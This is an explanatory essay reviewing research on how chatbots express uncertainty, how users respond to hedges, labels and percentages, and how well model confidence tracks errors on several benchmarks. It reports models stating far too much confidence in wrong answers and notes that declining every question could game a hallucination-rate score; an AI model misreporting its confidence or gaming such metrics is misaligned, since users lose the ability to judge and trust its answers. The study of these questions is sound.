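The moderate tone raised trust even when the AI was inaccurate, so it could increase overreliance. It could also hide differences in accuracy. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time and another 50%. If a moderate tone earns the most trust and satisfaction for each, a developer who wants both will give the two AIs the same tone, and users won't be able to tell from it which AI is more accurate. The same goes for a single AI's good and bad answers.

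Codenames players performed better when the AI used a moderate tone, possibly because it encouraged them to weigh the AI's suggestion against their own ideas. They could do this because anyone can judge whether a word fits a clue, but a lay user can't judge a claim about FDA approval in the same way.

"Medium uncertainty" may also not have been a hedge at all. Xu and colleagues describe it as "expressed in plain text", which may mean that the AI just gave its suggestion with no marker of confidence. If so, the study found that people do best with plain statements and prefer them, and it provides no evidence for mild hedges. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty but put accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

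### Labels, percentages and hedged sentences

An interface can display confidence separately from the answer's wording, as a label or a percentage. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied these options through interviews, a survey and an experiment. Most of the researchers worked at Meta at the time, and all the participants were Americans who already used chatbots.

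The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. They all wanted to know how confident it was. One said this would help decide "how much research I should put in myself." But they understood confidence in very different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, the agreement among sources, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during one interview.

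A percentage is precise, but readers can still disagree about what it measures. One reader may take 85% to show that the chatbot has checked its answer, while another expects about one such answer in seven to be wrong. The first reader will probably check the answer less than the second.

In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. Almost everyone (947 people) said they sometimes checked chatbots' answers, while 39 never did and 14 always did. Those who checked mostly looked things up online or read the chatbot's sources, and seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was. About 95% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, which seems inconsistent with how people perform when researchers test them.

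In a June 2025 experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one screenshot each, for at least 30 seconds. Each screenshot contained a right or wrong answer about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw no cue about reliability. Others saw a confidence label, a more prominent bubble with the same information, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a confident or hedged sentence.

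Confidence cues made very little difference to how accurate people thought an answer was. On a five-point scale, they rated answers with a high-confidence cue 3.77 on average and those with a low-confidence cue 3.62. The gap is small, though statistically significant with thousands of participants. A random person who saw the high-confidence cue would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the low-confidence cue only about 55% of the time, splitting ties evenly. Even with a low-confidence cue, the average rating was on the accurate side of the midpoint. People weren't much better at spotting mistakes for themselves, rating right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

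No kind of confidence cue changed perceived accuracy significantly more than the others. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but in the experiment people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot least, significantly less than those who saw labels or source icons. In Warren and colleagues' analysis, the effect of high and low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics, which doesn't support their suggestion that confidence cues had weaker effects on medical questions.

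The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust fell by 1.4 points on average among people who had received a wrong answer and rose by about half a point among those who had received a right one, and the kind of cue no longer mattered. Trust fell most when a highly confident answer turned out to be wrong. Research on human speakers has similarly found that confident people are persuasive at first but lose more credibility when they turn out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots should err on the side of caution. But users penalize overconfidence only if they find out about the mistake, and lay users often won't.

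These results are weaker evidence about hedges than the study's size suggests. The hedged sentences were impersonal and mostly about sources, such as a remark that few sources listed the same plant-care instructions, rather than first-person statements like "I'm not sure". The hedge in the physics version was about possible "disagreement in the math world" over a textbook use of Newton's second law, which a reader who knows any physics would find odd. The study also measured only people's impressions of a single screenshot, and nobody had to choose a dose or decide whether to look one up. Rating an answer as slightly less accurate might lead some people to check it, or might not change what they do.

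Still, the cues barely moved ratings here, whereas reliance in the trivia game ranged from almost nobody to almost everybody depending on the phrase. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two studies worked. Zhou and colleagues' participants had only the phrase to go on, and saw so many phrases that the differences between them were obvious. Warren and colleagues' participants saw a complete answer with one cue and had nothing to compare it with. Ordinary chatbot use is somewhere in between, because people read complete answers but see enough of them to notice a change in tone.

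On this evidence, the safest choice for a designer is a clear hedge like "I'm not sure", because readers disagreed about what "I think" and "probably" mean. A sentence also has an advantage over a label or a percentage because it can explain what the doubt is about. The interviewees asked for this, and one suggested bolding the doubtful parts of an answer so users would know what to check. For the acne question, the hedge might be "I'm not sure the FDA has approved spironolactone for acne, but the drug's official label will list its approved uses." This wording makes clear whose doubt it is and where to find the answer. None of these experiments compared a hedge like this with "I'm not sure" alone.

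## How accurate must hedges be to help?

Hedges can make readers doubt right answers as well as wrong ones, so they do more good than harm only if enough of the hedged answers are wrong. The results of Kim and colleagues imply that first-person hedges help only if at least about a third of the hedged answers are wrong. A model that makes few mistakes must be very good at identifying them to reach that level. Readers also learn from experience, so misplaced doubt or confidence in earlier answers can make them worse at using later ones.

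### When is it worth checking?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which ink cartridge fits her printer. Buying the wrong cartridge would cost her $40. Looking up the right one on the manufacturer's website takes a few minutes, which she values at $2. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of an error, is greater than the cost of checking. She should therefore check if the chance of an error is above 5%, because 5% of $40 is $2.

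Suppose people ask 1,000 questions like this and the chatbot gets 95% right. The table shows what they would lose under four approaches.

| What people check | Cost of checking | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Everything | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 100 hedged answers, 40 of them wrong | $200 | $400 | $600 |
| 100 answers hedged at random, 5 of them wrong | $200 | $1,800 | $2,000 |

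Hedges that flag most of the errors save people $1,400, while random hedges save them nothing. The savings come entirely from separating the answers worth checking from the rest.

Even good hedges help only when the stakes are moderate. In the third row, 40% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 1% of the others. At those rates, the hedged answers aren't worth checking if a mistake would cost less than $5, and every answer is worth checking if it would cost more than $180. Someone about to take a blood pressure drug, for example, should look up the dose even when the chatbot's answer has no hedge, and she could be harmed if she takes the missing hedge as a reason not to.

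The table also assumes that checking always finds the right answer. If it did so only half the time, the chance of an error would have to reach 10% instead of 5% before checking the cartridge was worth $2.

People may act roughly as if they did these sums, even though they don't. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that overreliance is a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits. This would explain why adding an explanation to an AI's answer often fails to reduce overreliance, since reading the explanation may be no easier than doing the task. On this view, a hedge raises the reader's estimate of the chance of an error, while a link to a source makes checking easier.

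In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out the best policy for someone who has an easy but unreliable check and a reliable one that takes more effort. The person should accept an answer if the easy check scores it above an upper cutoff, reject it if the score is below a lower cutoff, and use the reliable check only in between. For a lay user, the model's tone is the easy check. A plain statement could mean "accept this", "I'm not sure" could mean "look this up", and "I don't know" could mean "ask someone else". Kiyani and colleagues show that the value of an easy check depends on how well calibrated and how decisive its scores are.

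### A break-even point

Real readers don't check every hedged answer, and those who do don't always find the correct answer. A more realistic calculation starts from what people did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The experiment compared hedged and unhedged answers, so we can estimate a break-even point from its results, although Kim and colleagues didn't calculate one.

In the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge on a wrong answer raised readers' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and a hedge on a right answer lowered it by 3.7 points. If *w* is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the average effect of a hedge is 8.4*w* − 3.7(1 − *w*) points, which is positive when *w* exceeds 3.7/12.1, or about 31%. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, so *w* must exceed 11.7/26.9, or about 43%, for them to help on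 average.

The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so about half of any randomly placed hedges would fall on wrong answers, which is above both break-even points. Random hedges would do harm in a more accurate model. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and puts first-person hedges on 100 answers at random, about 95 of the hedges will fall on right answers, and readers will end up with about three fewer correct answers. If the 100 hedges instead cover 40 of the 50 errors, readers will gain about one correct answer. With impersonal hedges in the same places, readers would lose about ten correct answers in the first case and about one in the second.

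One extra correct answer per 100 hedges is a small gain. People in the first-person group took about 11 seconds longer on hedged answers than on unhedged ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. At that rate, 100 hedges would take readers an extra 19 minutes. The extra correct answer would be worth that time if it were about a drug dose but not if it were about an ink cartridge. Even if a model hedged all 50 of its errors and nothing else, readers would get only about four more answers right, because hedges changed so few minds in this experiment.

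The table expresses the break-even point as how selective a model must be, measured by its chance of hedging a wrong answer divided by its chance of hedging a right one.

| Share of answers the model gets right | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 95% | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| 99% | 44 | 76 |

A figure below 1 means that random hedges would help. The requirement rises steeply with accuracy, so hedging well becomes harder as models improve, unless their ability to recognize their errors improves as fast as their accuracy.

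The same problem affects other kinds of warnings. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, concludes that they are worth using only when bad citations are common or when a person reviews the flagged ones and filters out the false alarms. A lay user who sees a hedge has to judge for herself whether it is a false alarm.

### How far to trust the break-even point

These figures are rough. Each of the four percentages for first-person hedges is based on about 184 answers, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way for the 8.4-point gain and 6 points for the 3.7-point loss, and both effects could be zero. Even the discrepancy mentioned earlier affects the result, since using 92.2% instead of 92.9% lowers the break-even point for first-person hedges from 31% to 26%.

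The choice of comparison matters more. The calculation compares hedged answers with unhedged answers from the same AI, so it leaves out any general caution that hedges create. When the AI was right, people who never saw a hedge got 88.5% of the questions right, slightly less than the 89.2% for people who saw a first-person hedge on the answer. By that comparison, first-person hedges did no harm, so they have no break-even point, and the break-even point for impersonal hedges falls to about 26%. This is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether a model should hedge at all, provided that the general caution is real and lasts. The 31% figure is more relevant to deciding which answers to hedge.

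The calculation also assumes that readers would treat hedges the same way if errors were rare, which they might not. Someone who looks up ten hedged answers and finds them all correct may stop checking, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit. If the hedges proved reliable, she might take them more seriously than the participants in a 20-minute study did. Two experiments that told people after each answer whether the AI had been right show how quickly people learn this way.

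### Games with accurate and misleading hedges

In the second part of the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, described in the previous section, people played 50 rounds. In each round, they saw a question about a capital city and an AI's complete answer, which included either a hedge or a strengthener. They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later, and then learned whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. Half the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on the AI would finish with zero points.

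Three groups of 25 people played different versions. In one, the AI always used strengtheners on right answers and hedges on wrong ones, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. Their reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% in the early rounds to about 1% after 20 rounds, while their reliance on answers with strengtheners rose from 94% to 99%.

In the overconfident version, five of the wrong answers in the first 20 rounds came with strengtheners. Players made the right choice in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the last 30, when the AI's tone was accurate again. In the underconfident version, five right answers in the first 20 rounds came with hedges. Players made the right choice in 66% of those rounds but recovered to 98% afterwards.

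The low scores in the first 20 rounds mostly result from the design, since anyone who followed the AI's tone would have scored 75%. The 86% is more revealing because by then following the tone would have given a perfect score. Players who had seen confident wrong answers no longer followed the tone consistently. They relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the other players, even though every hedged answer in their version was wrong. With 25 people, that difference may be noise, but it suggests that an overconfident model can make its own hedges less effective.

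The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well hedging works. Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to filter out people who weren't trying, which would also have removed some who tried but misread the hedges. More importantly, participants learned how reliable the hedged answers were by finding out immediately whether each one was right, which lay users often can't do.

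### Confident errors and lost trust

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants 60 questions with fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. A simulated AI answered each question and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents of real money on their judgment, and then saw the result. Except in the misleading rounds, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right.

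One group saw informative confidence percentages throughout. Another saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 normal questions. The first group bet seven cents on average and judged the AI correctly 89% of the time, compared with five cents and 78% for the second group.

A third group saw five right answers with confidence of 40% or less in the same position. Their bets fell by less than bets did after confident errors, as in Zhou and colleagues' game, where players forgave unwarranted doubt more easily than false confidence. But they earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards, close to the 4.0 cents earned after confident errors and well below the 5.2 cents earned by people who saw neither.

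In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Earnings afterwards | Average bet after question 40 | AI judged correctly, up to question 40 | AI judged correctly, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
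| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on people's bets. After five or more, people mostly recovered their ability to tell when the AI was right, but they kept betting less. Users who remember a chatbot's poor hedging could likewise remain reluctant to rely on it after its hedging improves.

Some of this caution was reasonable. Anyone who had just seen the AI be confidently wrong five times in a row had good reason to bet less, and participants could not know that it would become reliable again. Betting less looks like a mistake only because the researchers had arranged for the errors to stop. The loss of trust was also "lasting" only within an experiment that took under seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the longer gaps between real uses of a system might soften the reaction.

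The loss of trust spread between topics, though. When the researchers mixed math and trivia questions and put the confident errors in only one topic, bets fell in both, but more in the topic with the errors. People who use one chatbot for everything may therefore trust its good medical answers less after it is confidently wrong about a film.

Other evidence also suggests that too much doubt is harmful. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who worked with an AI that understated its confidence ignored more of its advice and improved their accuracy less than people who worked with a well-calibrated AI.

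### Recognizing a doubtful answer without having a better one

Players in these games could judge only the AI's tone or its percentage. *What large language models know and what people think they know* tested how people respond to real explanations from language models. In its main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, older models from OpenAI and Google. Others saw trivia questions with short answers from GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, taken from their output probabilities.

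Besides overestimating the models' accuracy, participants who read the ordinary explanations were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimated chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 59% or 60% with all three models, while the models' internal confidence scored 75% for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 78% for GPT-4o. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors, most of which readers didn't get from the explanations.

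In the second experiment, each answer came with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates closely followed the stated confidence. Longer explanations also raised the estimates, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would score 50%, and the difference could easily be chance. A long explanation after a hedge may therefore weaken the warning.

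The researchers then reanalyzed their data to see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants had seen hedges on all sorts of answers, so they had no reason to think the wording was informative. People who used a model with consistently matched wording might learn to take more notice of it.

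However, in the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also had to choose an answer of their own, the matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. As in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to choose a better one.

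The results also show that the break-even example is demanding. A model that hedged 40 of its 50 errors and only 60 of its 950 right answers would score 87% on the same measure, counting ties as half. None of the three models came close, even with direct access to its internal confidence. All three are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover the full range of confidence, so the scores don't show how well current models separate their errors from their right answers in everyday use.

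### Do people learn to ignore hedges?

A person who uses a chatbot every day could see thousands of hedges a year, and might stop noticing them. Experiments on hedging rarely last longer than one session, so there is very little direct evidence on this. Players in Zhou and colleagues' study paid more attention to accurate hedges as the game went on, but they played only 50 rounds and got instant feedback, so the result is weak evidence about a year of ordinary use.

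Research on other kinds of algorithmic help has the same gap. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials in which algorithms helped people make decisions. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behavior changes as they get used to the help. They define the habituation effect as the difference in outcomes, measured at the same point, between people who have had an algorithm's help all along and people who are getting it for the first time. To test for this effect, a company could switch on hedges for some users in January and for others in June. If the January group checked fewer hedged answers in June than the June group did, people would be getting used to the hedges.

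In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) suggests that people have stopped noticing standard AI disclaimers. But the survey, in which 52 people each rated about ten short texts, did not vary how often anyone saw a disclaimer. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, averaging 3.12 out of 5 for texts with no disclaimer and 3.11 for texts about AI with a disclaimer in a banner at the top. Because participants reported being influenced by disclaimers that weren't there, their answers are probably not a good guide to whether they ignore real ones.

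Hospitals and clinics offer better evidence, because their software has been warning doctors and nurses for years. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines. The study tested two explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts. One is overload, where people get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, where any alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

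The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders if more of them were repeats about the same patient. But when the clinics introduced a new reminder, acceptance did not decline over the following months. That part of the study covered only six reminders and 46 clinicians. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians who got more reminders may also have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients, although the researchers tried to adjust for this.

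False alarms seem to be particularly damaging. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes staff who ignored alarms or switched them off after too many false ones. Some of the ignored alarms could have meant that a patient was getting worse.

Unlike an alarm, a hedge doesn't interrupt anyone or demand a response, which may make it less annoying but also easier to skip. Clinicians can often see for themselves that an alert is pointless, but a lay user usually has to check the answer to find out that a hedge was unnecessary.

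If hedges work like clinical reminders, whether people keep noticing them will depend largely on how accurate they are. In the example of a model that is right 95% of the time, a user who looked up every randomly hedged answer would find a mistake once in 20 tries and have good reason to stop. If the hedges covered 40 of the 50 errors, she would find a mistake in two of every five tries. A user who has stopped checking won't discover that a newer model's hedges are better, so a company that starts with careless hedges may struggle to get people to notice good ones later.

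## Does a model's stated confidence track its errors?

A model can hedge its mistakes only if it has some signal of which answers are wrong and its wording follows that signal. Recent models have such a signal, since they are usually more confident when they are right, but they often state far too much confidence. Their wording follows the signal only loosely. Readers can tell something about how sure a model is from whether it hedges, but very little from whether it chooses "probably" or "I think".

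### Estimating a model's confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to read its output probabilities. A model writes in short chunks of text called tokens, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If it puts 55% on "Yes" and 45% on "No" after the question about spironolactone and acne, its internal confidence in "Yes" is 55%. Longer answers are harder to measure this way, because the model divides its probability among many ways of saying the same thing. Companies also often keep these probabilities private.

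Repeated sampling, as in the earlier example of asking about spironolactone twenty times, works with any chatbot, but twenty answers take about twenty times as much computation as one.

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. The model generates that number like any other text, so this measures stated rather than internal confidence. But outsiders testing a commercial model often can't get a better measure.

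ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, review the early research on asking. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models could give well-calibrated confidence if researchers prompted them in the right way. Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that simply asking for a probability gave useful estimates without any access to a model's internals. Xiong and colleagues found that the numbers were often too high, although more capable models did better.

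### Calibration error and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*c* − *a*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, *c* is the group's average confidence, and *a* is the share of the group's answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and states only two levels of confidence.

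| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10, or 13 points.

Researchers score a model's discrimination the same way they scored the readers in the last section, by how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. This score is called AUROC. The model in the table gave 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 900 pairs, and the two answers tie in 1,075. Counting each tie as half, the model scores 63%.

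A model can have a perfect ECE and still discriminate poorly. If this model had said 75% and 50% instead of 90% and 60%, its ECE would be zero, but its discrimination would still be 63%. A model that always states its average accuracy, like the earlier one that was "70% sure" of everything, also has an ECE of zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Discrimination matters more for deciding which answers to hedge. A developer who knows that a model's confidence runs 15 points too high can subtract 15, but no such correction can separate two answers that the model gives the same number.

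### Overconfident about open problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that a recent model's stated chances of success did not match how often it succeeded, but still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't. In August 2026, they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, which studies shapes using differential equations. The model had to choose problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and state its chance for each. The researchers later dropped eight problems that had already been solved and five with flawed or unclear wording. The model worked on the remaining 87 until September 1 and solved nine, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

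| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) |

The model's stated confidence implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved 9. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 51 percentage points. Still, it tended to give somewhat higher confidence to the problems it solved, with a discrimination of 71%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore sensibly start with the problems rated 80%, but would be wrong to expect the model to have solved 80% of them.

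The design makes the model look more overconfident than it might otherwise. The model selected problems it had rated as solvable, so the list was bound to include many it had overrated. Predicting the outcome of a research project is also harder than judging an answer already written. With only nine successes, the true discrimination could easily be 20 points higher or lower than 71%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

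More models have taken Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts in many subjects. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* asks each model for an answer and a confidence, ranks the models by accuracy, and reports their calibration error. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

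Scores from early 2025 were poor, with accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. The table shows some later scores from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article that reproduces Scale's figures as of May 2026. For comparison, the last column gives the error that a model with the same accuracy would get if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer.

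| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 | 92 |

Much of the apparent progress in calibration comes from higher accuracy. A model that always claims certainty has a calibration error of 92 points if it gets 8% of answers right and 54 points if it gets 46% right, even though its confidence is no better at tracking its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error was only slightly lower than such a model's. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did state lower confidence in their wrong answers, but it was still far too high.

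The top model on Scale's leaderboard now answers 55% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up answers 46.5% correctly, with a calibration error of 20 points, the lowest listed. The runner-up is almost exactly as accurate as Gemini but has less than half its calibration error, so a model doesn't have to be as overconfident as Gemini on hard questions.

The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in everyday use. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly, which favors questions where a wrong answer looks right. Someone asking a chatbot about a common drug will ask that kind of question less often, but the model's confidence will be least useful to her when she does.

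### A test that scores the confidence itself

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. They ranked the models by Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a model does best on average by stating its true confidence. Someone who guesses among four options and always says "25%" scores 0.1875.

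Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, both at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from Google, at 0.367. Its stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Within each generation, a company's larger models scored better than its smaller ones, so people who use a chatbot built on a cheaper model may get worse hedges as well as worse answers.

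Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and scored 0.103. It would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, so its stated confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer scored 0.105 despite answering only 70.5% correctly. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer was much better than Gemini at telling which answers were doubtful. However, this was one person with internet access and a minute per question, and someone searching the web usually knows whether they have found the answer.

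Only someone who had been there could answer some of the questions, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Models tended to give the honest response to these, a confidence of 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was most overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about exact words in famous books. Models apparently recognize questions they can't possibly answer more easily than they recognize their own mistakes on questions that look answerable, which make up most of what lay users ask.

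### Declining to answer

Some benchmarks measure whether models decline questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in subjects including health, law and business. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer.

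Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on this test, 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about 57% of the time. About one in eight of its full answers is wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a remarkably low hallucination rate of 4%, but a model could reach zero by declining every question. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the next-lowest rate at 8%, probably because it declines many questions rather than because it is unusually good at spotting its own errors. A low hallucination rate helps users only if the model also answers plenty of questions correctly.

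The scoring also sets a low bar for answering. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, giving that answer earns *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. A model could therefore score very well by declining to answer when *p* is below 50% and answering without a hedge when it is above 50%. But the person buying an ink cartridge in the last section needed a warning whenever the chance of an error was above 5%.

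According to an Anthropic system card (a safety report published with a model), Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than the older Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The two models are about equally useful to an average user, but a user who can't check the answers was arguably better off with Mythos 5.

### Do models put their doubt into words?

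All these tests prompt the model for a number or allow it to decline. A lay user usually gets a paragraph of prose, and the model has to express its doubt there without being asked.

In 2023, language models hardly ever expressed confidence or doubt unless the prompt asked them to. In a separate part of their trivia-game study, Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt just asked the question, 5% of answers contained a hedge or a strengthener according to the paper's text, or 0% according to its table. When the prompt asked for an expression of certainty, about 65% did. Across all the prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges.

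Strengtheners were a poor sign that an answer was correct, since 47% of the answers that had one were wrong. Of the hedged answers, 68% were wrong. That is well above the break-even point of about 31% for first-person hedges, but the paper's figures imply that roughly 55% of all the answers were wrong, so even random hedges would have exceeded it. Knowing that an answer was hedged raised the chance that it was wrong from about 55% to 68%, which gives a reader some help, but not a lot.

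Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested faithfulness directly. For each claim in an answer, they compared its decisiveness, meaning how likely a reader would think the claim is from the wording alone, with the model's internal confidence in it:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

For an answer with several claims, the researchers averaged the gaps between how decisively the model stated each claim and its internal confidence in it. To estimate internal confidence, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and counted how many did not contradict the first. Another model, Gemini Ultra, judged how decisive the answers were and whether they contradicted the first, and its judgments agreed well with people's.

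Suppose a model says flatly that Barack Obama was born in 1961, but only 12 of the 20 further answers are consistent with that. Its decisiveness is 1, its confidence is 0.6, and its faithfulness is 0.6. "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" would score higher. A model also loses points if it hedges an answer it is sure of.

A model that is nearly always confident could get a high average by never hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues gave equal weight to every level of internal confidence from 0 to 1, so that a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five models from OpenAI and Google scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none of them hedged. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set of questions when told to hedge if uncertain, but only 0.59 on the other. Most of the rest stayed below 0.6. The models started hedging, but often on answers they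 gave consistently, while still stating inconsistent answers flatly.

### Do a model's phrases have their own meaning?

Yona and colleagues interpreted each phrase as a human reader would. A model might still use "perhaps" oddly but consistently. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, an app could translate the word for users, or frequent users could learn what it meant.

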